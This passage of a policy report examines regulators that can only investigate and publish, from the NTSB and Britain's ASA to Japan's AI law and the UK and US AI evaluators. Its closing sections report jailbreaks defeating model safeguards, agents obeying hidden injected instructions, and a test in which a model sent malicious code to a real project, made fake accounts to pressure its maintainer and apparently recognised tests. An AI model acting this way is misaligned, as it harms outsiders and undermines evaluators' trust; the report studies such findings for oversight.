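| Johnson, workplace safety | Workplaces near a slightly smaller penalty | 73% fewer violations | Inspections and fines |
| Baker and colleagues, drinking water | Similar systems with weaker disclosure duties | About 33% fewer health violations | Enforceable water standards |
| Burgess and colleagues, Welsh schools | English schools, which kept their tables | Almost two GCSE grades lost per pupil | Inspection and public funding |
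| Besley and colleagues, hospital waits | Welsh hospitals without star ratings | Shorter waits in England | Dismissal of managers |
| Ho and colleagues, Los Angeles restaurants | Southern counties without new grades | No detectable effect on illness | Closure of unsafe kitchens |
| Hibbard and colleagues, Wisconsin hospitals | Hospitals with a private report or none | More improvement work at named hospitals | None, but the publisher's members bought care |

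Johnson's study shows most clearly how hard it is to separate the effect of publicity from the fear of inspection. A factory just above the threshold for a press release and one just below it paid almost the same fine, so the fine cannot explain why only the workplaces near the first one improved. This is good evidence that publicity has an effect beyond that of the fine. But each press release also told nearby workplaces that OSHA was inspecting in their area and charging tens of thousands of dollars for violations, so they may have improved because they feared bad publicity or because they feared an inspection.

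Johnson tried to distinguish fear of publicity from fear of inspectors. If managers had used the press releases as a guide to what OSHA was looking for, the faults described in them should have fallen most, but other faults fell at least as much. The named workplaces also seemed to improve more than workplaces with similar fines and no press release, although both groups already knew about OSHA's penalties. These tests make fear of inspectors a less likely explanation but do not rule it out, because a manager might conclude that inspectors were active and fix everything. The result on unions also fits both explanations, because OSHA often inspects after a worker complains, and organised workers may find it easier to complain.

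It is also unclear how the results would change if the regulators could only publish. Publicity might have less effect, because managers would have no fine to fear. It might also have more effect, because companies would still have the cheapest faults left to fix, which companies under a strict regulator have already fixed. None of the studies compared the same kind of publicity with and without a fine behind it, so they cannot settle the question.

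The Wisconsin experiment comes closest to testing publication as the only sanction. The Alliance had no formal power over the hospitals, although its members bought care from them. The private reports also let the researchers separate the effect of being named from the effect of learning one's own results. An academic audit of commercial face-analysis systems also comes close, since the researchers had no authority over the companies they named. Osaka was legally closer than either, but it is a single episode with no comparison group.

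The successful schemes shared several features. The Wisconsin report, the school tables, the star ratings and the water reports all judged many organisations by the same measure, so a poor result was hard to dismiss as bad luck or unfair selection. Most came out regularly, and managers knew that another result was coming. Managers understood the faults, such as a missing guard rail or a long waiting list, and could correct them. In each case a union, a group of employers, a health minister or someone else able to act on the result had seen it.

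Customers' switching mattered less than the theory of publicity suggests. Water users had no other supplier, Wisconsin patients stayed with their hospitals, and school league tables worked equally well where schools faced little competition. In Los Angeles, diners moved to cleaner restaurants, but a re-examination did not find the health benefit first reported.

But in every success, the people at risk were the organisation's own patients, pupils, customers or workers, who had some contact with managers and some standing to complain. None of these studies tested whether publicity protects strangers, such as people who live downwind of a factory. The share-price studies found little or no reputational loss in cases of that kind.

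## The record of bodies with no binding powers

A few national bodies have operated for years with little power except to publish. Nobody has compared them with similar bodies that could punish, so their histories are weaker evidence than the Wisconsin hospital experiment. But the histories cover much longer periods and show what happened when a company or a minister refused to act.

### How the National Transportation Safety Board counts success

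Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation. It made the Board a separate agency in 1974 because the department's own rules and decisions might contribute to a crash. The Board hears appeals from pilots whose licences the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has revoked, but it cannot make anyone act on its accident reports, which is why the court in *Joshi* would not review one.

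The Board sends each recommendation to whoever can best correct the fault, such as a regulator, an airline or a manufacturer, and can do so before the investigation ends. The U.S. Code's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations* requires the Secretary to answer in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. Board staff study each reply and draft a classification for the members to approve. A recommendation stays open, sometimes with the label "unacceptable response", until the Board decides that the recipient has done enough or never will. Recommendations usually stay open for several years, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

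In September 2022, for example, a de Havilland Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing all ten people aboard. Investigators found that a small lock ring was missing from the mechanism that adjusts the tail, so part of the mechanism had unscrewed in flight. At the Board's request, the manufacturer now tells mechanics to fit a new ring whenever they take it apart. The Board closed that recommendation and two related ones in April 2026.

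According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the Board has closed. This rate is cumulative, so it changes little from year to year. It stayed between 80.5% and 82.5% from 1988 to 2008, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009). If the Board closed another 125 recommendations, as many as it closed in 2025, and recipients had rejected all of them, the rate would still be about 81%.

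The rate also leaves out open recommendations, however long the recipient has resisted them. In 2025 the Board closed 15 recommendations to the FAA, nine as acceptable and six as unacceptable. At the end of the year, another 60 were still open with responses it considered unacceptable. An agency can therefore keep a recommendation out of the rate for years by continuing to discuss a change it does not intend to make.

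On the railways, the choice of what to count makes a large difference. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025), at the University of Maryland's Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, counted all 81 recommendations that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) made to the Federal Railroad Administration from 2015 to 2024. The agency had fully carried out five (6%), which slightly understates its record because some of the recommendations were recent. It also had a poor record on older recommendations. *Examining the state of rail safety in the aftermath of the derailment*, the NTSB's testimony about a derailment in Ohio, lists 116 recommendations to the agency that the Board had closed after judging the agency's response unacceptable.

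In the Board's rate, a trivial change counts as much as an expensive one. For example, the Board asked the federal pipeline regulator to publish a bulletin encouraging companies to adopt safety management systems. The regulator published it in March 2025, and the Board recorded a success whether or not any company followed the advice.

The rate understates the Board's influence in one respect, because it excludes changes that companies make without a formal recommendation. The Board counted 356 of these in 2025. For example, after a light rail vehicle hit the barrier at the end of its line in Norristown, Pennsylvania, the operator worked with investigators and cut the speed limit on the approach from 15 to 5 miles per hour. The Massachusetts railroad commissioners also settled many complaints informally.

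### Eighteen years of asking for ADS-B In

The Board depends on the FAA to act on many of its larger proposals, because the FAA can make rules about the equipment aircraft carry. One of their longest disagreements is about ADS-B, a system for locating aircraft. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, and ADS-B In shows pilots the positions other aircraft broadcast. In 2010 the FAA published a rule requiring ADS-B Out in busy airspace from January 2020. The Board has also recommended ADS-B In since 2008, according to WTOP (2026), but the FAA did not require it.

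On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that ADS-B In would have given the jet's crew about a minute to identify the helicopter instead of 19 seconds, according to AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act* (2026). Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026) reports that Jennifer Homendy, the Board's chairwoman, later told senators the accident would not have happened if a bill requiring the equipment had been law.

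Some changes came quickly. In March 2025 the Board issued urgent recommendations about a helicopter route that passed too close to one runway's approach path, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately. Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, told senators that the agency had also closed routes and reduced the airport's hourly arrivals. But the FAA began restricting helicopters right after the crash, before the Board had recommended anything, so the deaths may explain the speed better than the Board's advice does.

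A requirement for new equipment was harder to get, because airlines and private owners would have to pay for it. The Board finished its investigation in January 2026 with 50 recommendations, including one to require ADS-B In wherever aircraft already had to carry ADS-B Out. The ROTOR Act, which would do this, had passed the Senate without opposition in December 2025. In February the House voted on it under a procedure that needs a two-thirds majority, and it fell one vote short. Air traffic controllers in Alaska had been using ADS-B since 2001, but Sam Graves, who chaired the House transportation committee, called it "an emerging technology" and objected to a blanket mandate, according to AVweb.

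Graves and his Democratic counterpart offered their own bill, the ALERT Act, and said it dealt effectively with the Board's 50 recommendations. The Board denied this in a letter to two House committees, which it made public (NTSB, 2026). An NTSB table comparing the two bills with what the Board had asked for listed five kinds of airspace where the Board wanted ADS-B In, and the ALERT Act did not require it in any of them. Homendy accused the bill's supporters of using the Board's name, and the families' grief, to sell weaker rules. Politicians wanted the Board's endorsement because people trusted its work, so the Board could pressure them by publicly withholding it.

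The House later passed a version of the ALERT Act, and the two chambers then had to reconcile their bills. In July, NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy complained that the country was no closer to closing many of the safety gaps behind the crash (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). On 17 November, the leaders of both transportation committees agreed in principle that aircraft with ADS-B Out must also carry ADS-B In (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). By early December they had not settled the rules for military aircraft. Meanwhile, after the Board and lawmakers raised concerns, the Army postponed its plan to resume helicopter training near the airport (AVweb, *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*).

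The FAA may have been justified in resisting for so long, because it normally has to weigh the costs and benefits of a new rule, whereas the Board can recommend a change without showing that it is worth the money. The Board's publicity did not persuade the FAA, and it took the crash to make Congress willing to act. By then the Board had a specific proposal ready and had argued for it publicly for years, which helped to shape what Congress did.

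### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In 2021 President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set up a similar board for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board could not subpoena anyone, and its members worked part-time. Some came from federal agencies and others from companies such as Google and the security firm Palo Alto Networks, according to The Washington Times (2024).

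The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee examined this design at a hearing in January 2024, published as *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company, said that if air crash investigations worked the same way, the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and an executive from Delta would conduct them. She wanted an independent agency with full-time investigators and subpoena power. John Miller, of a technology trade association, worried that if the board could issue subpoenas, companies with a seat on it would in effect be subpoenaing their competitors.

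The Department of Homeland Security had drafted a bill to meet this objection, CISA's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*. Only the board's federal members would have voted on subpoenas, and two-thirds of them would have had to agree. To encourage companies to hand over documents voluntarily, the bill would have prevented journalists from obtaining those documents under the Freedom of Information Act and regulators from basing a penalty on them alone. A company that waited for a subpoena would have lost those protections. Congress did not pass the bill.

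The board nevertheless published a severe report on Microsoft in April 2024. In 2023 hackers linked to China had broken into the company's email service and read the mail of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They used a stolen digital key that Microsoft had issued in 2016 and should have retired. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul".

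Microsoft cooperated, so the lack of a subpoena power did little harm in this case. The board's questions also prompted Microsoft to correct a public statement before the board published anything. In September 2023 Microsoft posted an account of how the hackers probably got the key. It later realised it had no evidence for this account, but corrected the post only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

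The board had advised Microsoft to consider putting security work ahead of new features. In May 2024 the chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to put security first whenever the two conflicted, and the company tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. In June its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every problem the report identified.

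This is a striking response to a board with no powers, but the report was not its only cause. Microsoft had already announced a security programme in November 2023, and in January 2024 it disclosed a separate break-in by Russian hackers. The federal government was a major customer, and the victims of the breach the report covered included officials who could influence its purchases. A software company with no government customers might have ignored the same criticism.

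In January 2025, after the change of president, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was investigating how a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon had penetrated American telephone companies, and it never finished. Because the board was created by executive order and its members had no protected terms, the department could stop an inquiry without asking Congress or giving a reason related to its work.

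NTSB members have more statutory protection. They serve five-year terms after Senate confirmation, and the president may legally remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump nevertheless removed the Board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before his term ended. The Board continued its work because it had other members, its own staff and a statute that required it to investigate crashes.

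### Advertising and the press

The British advertising industry set up its own watchdog, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA). Advertisers once tried to stop it from publishing its rulings. The ASA cannot fine anyone, but it is much stronger than that suggests because the businesses that carry advertisements cooperate with it.

If an advertiser ignores a ruling, the ASA's sister committees can ask newspapers, poster companies and websites to refuse its advertisements. They can also ask Royal Mail to withdraw the advertiser's bulk discount, and they can make a company that has used offensive posters submit new ones for approval. Broadcasters must obey ASA rulings as a condition of their licences, which the communications regulator Ofcom can enforce with fines. For misleading advertisements outside broadcasting, the ASA can refer a persistent offender to Trading Standards, the local officials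 who enforce consumer law.

In the 1980s a company called Tobyward kept making false claims for a slimming product after Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) had upheld complaints. The ASA referred the case to the Director General of Fair Trading, who had just gained the power to seek injunctions against misleading advertisements, and the High Court granted one. The judge thought it was in the public interest for courts to support self-regulation. Advertisers therefore know that a court can stop them if they defy the ASA.

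The ASA cannot compel companies to provide evidence, but under the advertising code a company must hold proof of a factual claim before publishing it. If the company will not show the proof, the ASA can rule against it for that reason alone.

Newspaper publishers set up the Press Complaints Commission in 1991 to avoid regulation by statute, and paid for it through a levy. Its main sanction was to make a newspaper print the Commission's criticism. It could not compel an editor to hand over documents or answer questions, and no other regulator was ready to act on its findings.

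The Press Complaints Commission's weakness became obvious after a reporter at the News of the World went to prison in 2007 for intercepting voicemail messages. The Commission did not question the editor, Andy Coulson, because his resignation had put him outside its authority. When The Guardian revealed in 2009 that the practice had been much more widespread, the Commission reported that it had seen no new evidence that the News of the World had misled it. It withdrew its report in 2011, as the extent of the hacking became clear.

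Publishers could also leave the Commission. The group that owned the Daily Express stopped paying in January 2011, and the Commission lost its authority over the group's newspapers. The Commission also relied on newspapers to publicise its criticism of them, so their publishers had considerable control over how many people heard about it.

The Commission agreed in 2012 to wind itself up, and its successor, the Independent Press Standards Organisation, opened in 2014. Most large publishers joined. The new body can investigate serious failings and fine a publisher up to £1 million, but it imposed no fines in its first ten years.

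### The Groceries Code Adjudicator

Britain's largest supermarkets buy from thousands of suppliers, many of which depend on their business. A code of practice in force since 2010 forbids abuses such as changing an agreed price retrospectively. But a supplier that complained risked losing its contract, so Parliament created the Groceries Code Adjudicator in 2013 to enforce the code against the ten biggest retailers.

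The Adjudicator could arbitrate individual disputes and demand documents during an investigation. After finding a breach, it could at first only recommend changes and make the retailer publish information about the breach. The Act also allowed fines, but only once ministers had set a maximum. In April 2015 they set it at 1% of the retailer's British turnover, but the Adjudicator could not fine retailers for earlier conduct.

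The first investigation was therefore a test of naming a company without fining it. In January 2016 the Adjudicator, Christine Tacon, reported that Tesco had seriously broken the code by delaying payments to suppliers, sometimes to improve its own figures. One supplier had waited more than a year for a multi-million-pound sum. Tacon's recommendations included that Tesco stop deducting money unilaterally and train its buyers in the code. Tesco apologised and said it had already changed how it treated suppliers.

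YouGov's annual survey for the Adjudicator suggests that the whole industry improved. In 2014, 79% of the suppliers who answered had experienced a problem covered by the code in the previous year, compared with 36% in 2020. YouGov asked suppliers about each retailer by name, and the Adjudicator published the results, so retailers could see how they compared with their competitors.

This evidence is limited because suppliers chose whether to answer, and the Adjudicator's power to fine took effect early in the period. Tesco was under criminal investigation over its accounts and had replaced its chief executive in 2014, so it had other strong reasons to reform its dealings with suppliers. Still, most of the improvement came without a fine. When the Adjudicator found in 2019 that the Co-op had broken the code, it could have fined the company but made recommendations instead.

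### The Parliamentary Ombudsman and the Bradley ruling

If a government department will not put right an injustice that the Parliamentary Ombudsman has found, the Ombudsman can lay a special report before both Houses of Parliament. Departments usually comply, but when they refuse, it tends to be in cases where putting things right would be expensive.

In 2006 the Ombudsman, Ann Abraham, reported on workers who had lost much of their pension when their employers' schemes collapsed. Tens of thousands of people had lost money. She found that official leaflets were misleading about how safe company pensions were, and that this was maladministration, the legal term for bad or careless administration. The government rejected her findings, and Henry Bradley and three other pension scheme members went to court.

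In R (Bradley) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (2008), the Court of Appeal held that a minister may reject the Ombudsman's finding of maladministration, but only for cogent reasons. Even if the minister's own view of the facts is reasonable, he must have a good reason to prefer it to the view of the Ombudsman, who has investigated. This ruling fell between the positions of the two sides. Bradley's side had argued that a finding should bind the minister unless a court set it aside, while the government had argued that the minister could reject any finding with which he reasonably disagreed.

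The court held that the minister had acted irrationally in rejecting the finding about the leaflets, because he had no adequate answer to Abraham's reasoning. It did not order him to pay anything. After a long campaign by the workers and their supporters in Parliament, the government had already announced in December 2007 that a public scheme would raise the workers' pensions to 90% of what they had expected.

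The ruling helped again after the near-collapse of the insurer Equitable Life. In 2009 the High Court applied it and overturned some of the Treasury's reasons for rejecting the Ombudsman's findings about regulatory failures. The next year, a new government agreed to pay policyholders about £1.5 billion, roughly a third of their estimated losses.

*Bradley* makes it harder for ministers to reject an Ombudsman's finding than to refuse the recommended remedy. In 2024 the Ombudsman found that officials had been too slow to tell women born in the 1950s about a rise in their state pension age, and recommended compensation of £1,000 to £2,950 each. That December ministers accepted the finding of maladministration and apologised, but refused to pay, arguing that compensation would be poor value for public money.

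Even so, the *Bradley* rule helps a regulator that can only publish. The company or official still makes the final decision but has to engage with the evidence, and a judge can check that they did. The American duty to answer the NTSB within 90 days has a similar purpose. English judges developed the rule for ministers, however, so a legislature that wanted private companies to give cogent reasons would have to say so in a statute.

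### Five conditions compared

The table compares the bodies on five conditions that affected what their reports achieved. The entry for the Groceries Code Adjudicator describes its position before April 2015.

| Body | Access to evidence | Second body able to act | Repeated dealings | Audience that cares | Funding and tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Transportation Safety Board | Subpoenas | The FAA, other regulators and Congress | Yes | Passengers, pilots and bereaved families | Yearly budget from Congress; five-year terms |
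| Cyber Safety Review Board | Voluntary | Federal buyers and Congress | Few | Federal agencies that used Microsoft | Executive order; no protected terms |
| Advertising Standards Authority | Advertisers must prove their claims | Media owners, Ofcom and Trading Standards | Yes | Consumers and rival advertisers | Industry levy, which a separate body collects |
| Press Complaints Commission | Voluntary | None | Yes | Readers, who relied on the press for news of it | Industry levy; publishers could leave |
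| Groceries Code Adjudicator | Could demand documents | Ministers, who could activate fines | Yes | Suppliers | Compulsory levy on the retailers |
| Parliamentary Ombudsman | Powers like a High Court judge's | Parliament, and courts if a minister refuses | Yes | Complainants and their MPs | Public money; a fixed term that only Parliament can cut short |

Six cases are too few to rank the conditions, but a second body able to act seems especially important. The Press Complaints Commission is the only one of the six that lacked such a body, and it is also the clearest failure. But a second body may decline to act, as the Federal Railroad Administration usually did.

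Repeated dealings can help or harm a regulator with no binding powers. The supermarkets knew that suppliers would rate them again the next year. Newspaper editors also dealt with their Commission constantly, but this did not make it more demanding, because some of them sat on it and their employers paid for it.

The Cyber Safety Review Board influenced Microsoft even though it lacked secure tenure, but without that security it could not go on to report on the telephone companies. A company facing a body with no secure tenure may reasonably decide to wait for an election.

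### Whether new powers mean that publicity failed

Legislators often add powers to a body that could at first only publish, as they did with the Massachusetts railroad commission. Critics can take this as an admission that publicity did not work, while supporters can reply that legislators learned from years of published findings which powers the body needed. The order of events helps to show which explanation is right.

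The history of the Groceries Code Adjudicator supports neither view. Parliament included the power to fine in the original Act, before the Adjudicator had investigated anyone, and ministers activated it nine months before the Tesco report came out. The power was therefore not a response to how retailers had reacted to being named.

The press is a stronger example for the critics, because publishers accepted fines only after a scandal had destroyed the old Press Complaints Commission. But the Commission's worst problem was that it failed to discover how widespread phone hacking was, and the power to fine would not have helped it do so. Better access to evidence would probably have mattered more.

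ADS-B In is the supporters' best example, though progress has been slow. Congressional leaders have now agreed to write the Board's recommendation into law, but they have not proposed letting the Board make such rules itself. If it did, it would sometimes have to investigate its own rules, which would bring back the conflict of interest that Congress removed in 1974.

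## Government AI evaluators and Japan's AI law without penalties

Japan has come closest to a national trial of governing AI through investigation, advice and publicity. Its parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and the whole Act was in force by 1 September. The Act set no penalties, and in November 2026 the government outlined a bill to add some. By then the government had apparently never publicly named a company for misbehaving, the sanction that commentators had expected to make the Act effective.

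### What Article 16 allows

Most of the Act is about promoting AI. Article 16 (English text from Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025) requires the government to collect information about AI and analyse cases in which its misuse has infringed people's rights. The government must then give companies and others guidance, advice and information, or "take other necessary measures". Under Article 7, businesses that supply or use AI "must cooperate" with government measures. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* interprets this as a duty only to make reasonable efforts. The difference between a duty to cooperate and a duty to try has mattered little so far, because the Act contains no penalty for companies that refuse.

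Article 16 does not mention publishing a company's name; that idea comes from accounts of how the government would use the article. The Future of Privacy Forum, citing Japanese news reports, says officials would probably have the authority to name companies in serious cases. It argues that this threat could be a powerful deterrent because Japanese businesses value their reputation highly. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, written by lawyers, says more definitely that the government may publish a violator's name when it thinks this necessary.

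Minoru Kiuchi, the minister who took the bill through parliament, described a milder approach. The day before it passed, a member asked him whether it would help to prevent AI-generated child abuse images and sexual images of real people. Kiuchi replied that where existing laws fell short, officials could investigate under Article 16 and offer guidance, advice and information. In the answer quoted in 国会まるごとナビ's *性的ディープフェイクへAI法でどう対応するか*, a guide to parliamentary debates, he did not mention naming anyone.

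The lack of express wording could matter in court. Officials could probably warn people about a dangerous chatbot under the present law, because most Japanese scholars think officials need a statute only for publication that punishes or coerces. But if they named a company for ignoring their guidance, they would have to rely on the phrase "other necessary measures", and the company could argue that this is too vague to authorise a sanction.

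### The requests to X over Grok

The first prominent test came in January 2026, when users of the social network X were using its AI chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. On 16 January Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said that the Cabinet Office had asked X to improve its safeguards and reduce the output of such images. According to The Straits Times' *Musk's Grok AI faces scrutiny from Japan over sexualised images*, officials had also sent X written questions about how it prevented images that violated people's privacy, intellectual property or control over their own likeness.

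According to Bernama (2026), the government wanted X to report how it planned to deal with the problem, and might issue formal guidance under the AI law if nothing improved. Onoda added that legal measures were possible. X had not yet responded, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026).

X had just announced a change, though not one aimed at Japan. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) reports that X said on 15 January that Grok would no longer generate images of real people in a state of undress in places where such images are illegal. Onoda's press conference came afterwards, so it cannot have caused the announcement, though the Cabinet Office may have contacted X earlier. Onoda said that people could still create the images.

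Other governments had acted before Japan, and some had gone beyond making requests. Anadolu Ajansı's *Japonya'dan X platformuna, Grok'un müstehcen içerik üretmesine karşı önlem alınması çağrısı* reports that India ordered X on 2 January to carry out a review, Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia restricted it the next day. California's attorney general was investigating whether the images broke state law.

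Even this pressure did not work quickly. CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026) reported that on 26 January reporters could still use the tool to digitally undress people in Britain, the United States and the European Union. By then Britain had warned that it might ban X, and the EU opened an investigation that day. The dispute was still going on in November, when Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns Grok, according to ITmedia NEWS's *SpaceXをオレゴン州とバージニア州が提訴 Grokの性的画像生成で* (2026).

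Nobody can say how much the Japanese request contributed to any change in Grok. Japan had some influence because it is X's largest overseas market. But X was also dealing with governments that could block its service, fine it or take it to court, and any safeguard it added for them might have helped people in Japan too. A fair test would need a problem that only Japanese officials had taken up.

Onoda identified X as the recipient of a request, but this also was not a formal naming, because she did not publish a finding against it after an investigation. The government does not appear to have formally named any company under Article 16. A government working group disclosed that autumn that the government had withheld even the names of companies that refused to take part in its inquiries.

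### The bill to add penalties

The Cabinet Office set up the working group in October 2026 to review the law. Its seven members include lawyers, academics and the chief executive of an AI company. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises the minutes of the group's first meeting in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). One member said that voluntary information-gathering worked in some places and not in others, and that it might be time to make some disclosure compulsory. Another pointed out that Article 16 assumes somebody's rights have already been infringed, and asked whether officials could demand a report when harm was only a risk. Kiuchi had told parliament that officials could investigate such cases, but an investigation achieves little if the company does not have to answer.

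On 11 November the group heard from six companies. Anthropic's Japanese branch said developers' voluntary efforts were not enough, and supported clear rules and government oversight for those with the most advanced models. Google warned against a rigid approach, opposed duties before a model's release, and wanted incident reports limited to cases such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried that domestic companies would carry the burden if the rules did not reach foreign ones.

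A week later the group's draft gave its main complaint about the existing system, which was that some businesses had not cooperated with the government's inquiries under Article 16. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) notes that the draft did not identify the businesses or the inquiries. This was an obvious occasion for the government to try naming as a sanction, because announcing that a company had declined to answer would have required no technical judgement about its product.

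The government's AI strategy panel outlined the bill on 27 November. Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA* (2026) summarizes it from several Japanese and foreign news reports. The new duties would apply only to high-performance services that could cause widespread harm in Japan, including foreign services with enough Japanese users. Providers would have to block answers that help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They would also have to tell the government about serious harm or a concrete risk of it.

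If a provider's safeguards were inadequate, the government would first recommend a correction. If the provider ignored the recommendation without a valid reason, the government could order it to comply. Only a provider that disobeyed the order, or refused a demand for a report, would face a penalty. The 日本時事新聞 account of the earlier draft calls these penalties "indirect" because the government would not punish a provider for the original safety failure.

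The outline does not yet set a maximum fine or a deadline for reporting incidents. The newspaper Nikkei reported a maximum fine of 100 million yen, or about $627,000. For the deadline, the outline refers to the 15 days that California generally allows and the 72 hours in New York and Illinois laws due in 2027. Officials have not decided whether they need the power to inspect companies' premises. The government plans a public consultation and wants to submit the bill to parliament in 2027.

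According to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), the government's main reasons for revising the law are that cyberattacks exploiting AI are increasing and that the state's authority under the present law is seen as weak. VOV's *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* quotes Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister responsible, as saying that the rules were meant to ensure that the government could get information about AI when necessary or urgent.

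These reasons concern access to evidence more than the strength of bad publicity. Japan's experience shows that a duty to cooperate, with no consequence for refusing, left investigators without answers from some companies. It does not show that AI companies ignore published findings, because the government never published one. Britain's Press Complaints Commission similarly could not make editors answer questions about phone hacking.

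A fine of $627,000 could change the largest developers' behaviour even though the amount would be trivial to them, because lawyers who can advise against answering a voluntary questionnaire would find it harder to advise breaking the law. The bill would also allow binding orders on safeguards. The government could instead have used penalties only to obtain evidence and kept publicity as its only sanction for unsafe products.

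### The British and American evaluators

Britain and the United States have bodies that can test AI models themselves and publish what they find, which Japan's law did not provide for. Both bodies began without a statute of their own.

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It can employ experts, build tests and publish research, as any government department can, but it was not given legal power to demand a model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards but does not regulate. It also began as an AI safety institute, under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it in June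 2025.

Both need the developer's agreement to test unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Testers with such access can learn much more than they could from the public product, because the developer can switch off safety filters, lend engineers and explain how the model works. But the developer can also decide how long the testers have and which version they see.

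A developer's consent can also affect what the public learns. The British institute's first set of results, published in May 2024, covered five models that were already publicly available but identified them only by colours. The institute reported that all five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Readers couldn't tell whose model was worst, so no company had to fear losing customers to a safer rival. Because it didn't name the models, the institute acted as a research laboratory rather than a publication-only regulator.

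In November 2024 the two institutes jointly reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had tested it before release but published their findings about four weeks after customers began using it. The American testers found that publicly available jailbreaks defeated its safeguards in most cases. The British testers, who also used privately developed jailbreaks, routinely got past the safeguards too. The institutes cautioned readers not to take the results as a verdict on whether the model was safe to release. They had no standard to apply, so they could not report that Anthropic had fallen short of one.

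The evaluators have good reasons to withhold some material. A full account of a biological weapons test could help someone make a weapon, and a developer that knew the exact questions could train its next model to pass. Companies also want to protect trade secrets. But if the evaluator publishes only a summary, outsiders cannot check whether the test was fair, and often only the company has enough information to dispute the findings. The evaluator could reduce this problem by letting an independent expert see the complete results and publish an opinion on them.

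### The American reports on DeepSeek

CAISI published a much harsher assessment in September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission to test its models, because the company releases their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run them.

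The evaluators reported that, under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. They also tested AI agents, which carry out tasks such as reading and answering email, by hiding hostile instructions in the material the agents handled. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American models. The comparison was useful to buyers because it put named products through the same tests, as the Wisconsin report had done with hospitals.

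CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek was also part of a trade and security rivalry. The Trump administration's AI plan required CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof of American superiority and a warning against foreign AI. This political context gives sceptical readers a reason to ask why CAISI chose these models and tests, and makes the result easier for DeepSeek's supporters to dismiss, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

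CAISI's choice of subject may also reflect how it gets access to models. It could criticise DeepSeek without risking a working relationship, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic could respond to a hostile report by offering less access in future. An evaluator with a legal right to test every leading model would not have to worry about losing access.

Publicity is also less likely to get a model fixed once people can download it. DeepSeek can improve its next release, but it cannot recall the copies people have saved. Businesses that run those copies can add their own filters. A 94% compliance rate may even attract a few users, much as gamblers in Osaka used the governor's list to find open pachinko parlours.

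### Claude Mythos 5 and a test that reached outsiders

In October 2026, the British institute published damaging findings about Anthropic, a developer that worked with it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* describes a cybersecurity test that July in which the company's Claude Mythos 5 model sent malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

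The testers had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards, so the incident does not show how the ordinary product would have behaved. They later replayed the situation to find out whether the model had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. Telling it that the target was real and unrelated to the test did not make attacks less frequent. Yet when the testers asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. Some of their improvement may therefore reflect better detection of tests.

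Anthropic published its own analysis the same month, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Readers could compare the two accounts, whereas they usually get only a short statement from the company at the end of a regulator's report.

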